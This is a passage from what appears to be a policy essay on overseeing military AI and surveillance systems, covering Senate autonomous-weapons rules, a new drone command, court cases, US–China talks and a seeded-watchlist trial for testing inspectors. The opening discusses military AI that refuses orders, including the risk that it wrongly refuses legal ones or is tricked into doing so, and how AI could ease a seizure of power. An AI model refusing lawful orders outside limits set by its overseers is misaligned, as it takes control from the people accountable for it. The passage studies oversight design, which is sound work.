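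The most difficult objection is that an AI that refuses illegal orders can also refuse legal ones by mistake. An enemy might even trick it into treating a legal order as a coup. This is the same "fail to engage" problem that worried Katsas. As a workable compromise, the legislature could define a short list of orders that military AI must refuse, such as an order to use force against the legislature itself, and the army could test those refusals as it tests everything else. The supplier would still train the model, but an elected body would choose the limits.

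Nobody has yet carried out a coup this way, and armies still depend on very large numbers of people. The argument is a reason to watch who gains control as those numbers fall, though it doesn't show that a seizure of power is likely.

### Congress and the new drone command

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft rules for autonomous weapons would require human supervision and records of each target. Arms Control Today reports that the draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would be responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts.

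A central record contains only what units choose to report. The test office could verify much more, because its staff can run a weapon and see what it does, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also prohibits using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than several competing bills by Democratic senators.

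None of this is law. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In mid-November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. If the rules fail this year, they have a good chance of returning. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill the committee based its text on, is in line to chair the committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

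The Pentagon has sped up a plan to put its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with plans to send the President a choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command working by October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

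One headquarters could make drones safer, since a single office can impose the same tests and logs on all of them. The Senate committee recommended creating a command for robotic and autonomous systems. But a single headquarters would also put more machines under fewer people, which Davidson and his co-authors warn about. Its mission, as described, is mainly to build and supply drones, so Congress should first ask whether its commander could also order attacks with them. Delegated powers might leave Congress without a vote on that question.

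Congress may also find it harder to question suppliers. President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to handle those requests jointly with it, according to a news item beside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. A legislator who asks what a targeting model can do may then get an answer that the White House helped write.

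### What courts and inspectors can verify

Courts can test a factual claim if somebody with standing brings a case. The claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models did not hold up once the government had to support it before a judge. However, Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after the designation. Her earlier injunction protected the company until then, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Targeting systems do the most harm during such conflicts. Anthropic also had money and lawyers, which few people on a watchlist have.

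A judge can at least order the government to preserve evidence. Three watchdog groups sued over the secrecy of Project Meridian, a Pentagon initiative on future military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey. The Pentagon promised to keep the records, but Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered it to do so anyway on 23 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She noted that MITRE, the contractor running the project, had not shown the court its rules on keeping documents. Defense Daily reports that she thought the Pentagon was asking for trust without verification. An assessor should likewise not accept a supplier's promise about logs without verifying it.

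Inspectors with access to the system can check how it is used without waiting for a lawsuit. They can compare a watchlist with the files behind it, replay a day's alerts or ask an operator to explain an approval. But they depend on the records, and British police forces often fail to record how they use face recognition. An inspector who works for the minister, or needs the minister's permission to publish, may find misuse and be unable to do anything about it.

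### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

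Even a written agreement would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone with a human controller looks just like one without, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Each country could show the other its procedures and some logs, but neither is likely to reveal enough about its targeting systems to prove that the logs are complete.

The statements may still do some good. An officer who objects to removing people from a decision can now point to what his own president said. The most practical step came after an earlier summit in September, when the United States announced a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported. Either side can test it by calling. If an intruder or a faulty model sends a drone across a border, a quick and believable explanation could prevent a war, provided the two governments have practised using the line.

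### Testing the overseers

An assessor should ask each outside overseer when it last found something that the force operating the system had not reported. If it never has, the force may be excellent, or the overseer may be reading only what the force sends. The assessor should then ask whether the overseer can get the logs without the force's help and whether it can make the force stop using the system.

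A trial can answer part of this. With the chief officer's agreement, the assessor adds 20 consenting volunteers to the invented city's list of 10,000. Each volunteer's entry has an official signature but no proper reason for the listing. The software sends no patrol if it finds a volunteer. The inspector knows that a trial will happen sometime during the year, but not what it involves.

An inspector who reads 300 entries chosen at random has about a 46% chance of picking at least one of the 20. Four separate visits raise the chance to about 91%. But an inspector who accepts one of the 20 because a senior officer signed it has checked only that the force followed its own procedure, and would probably also accept an opposition politician's name if the chief officer had signed it.
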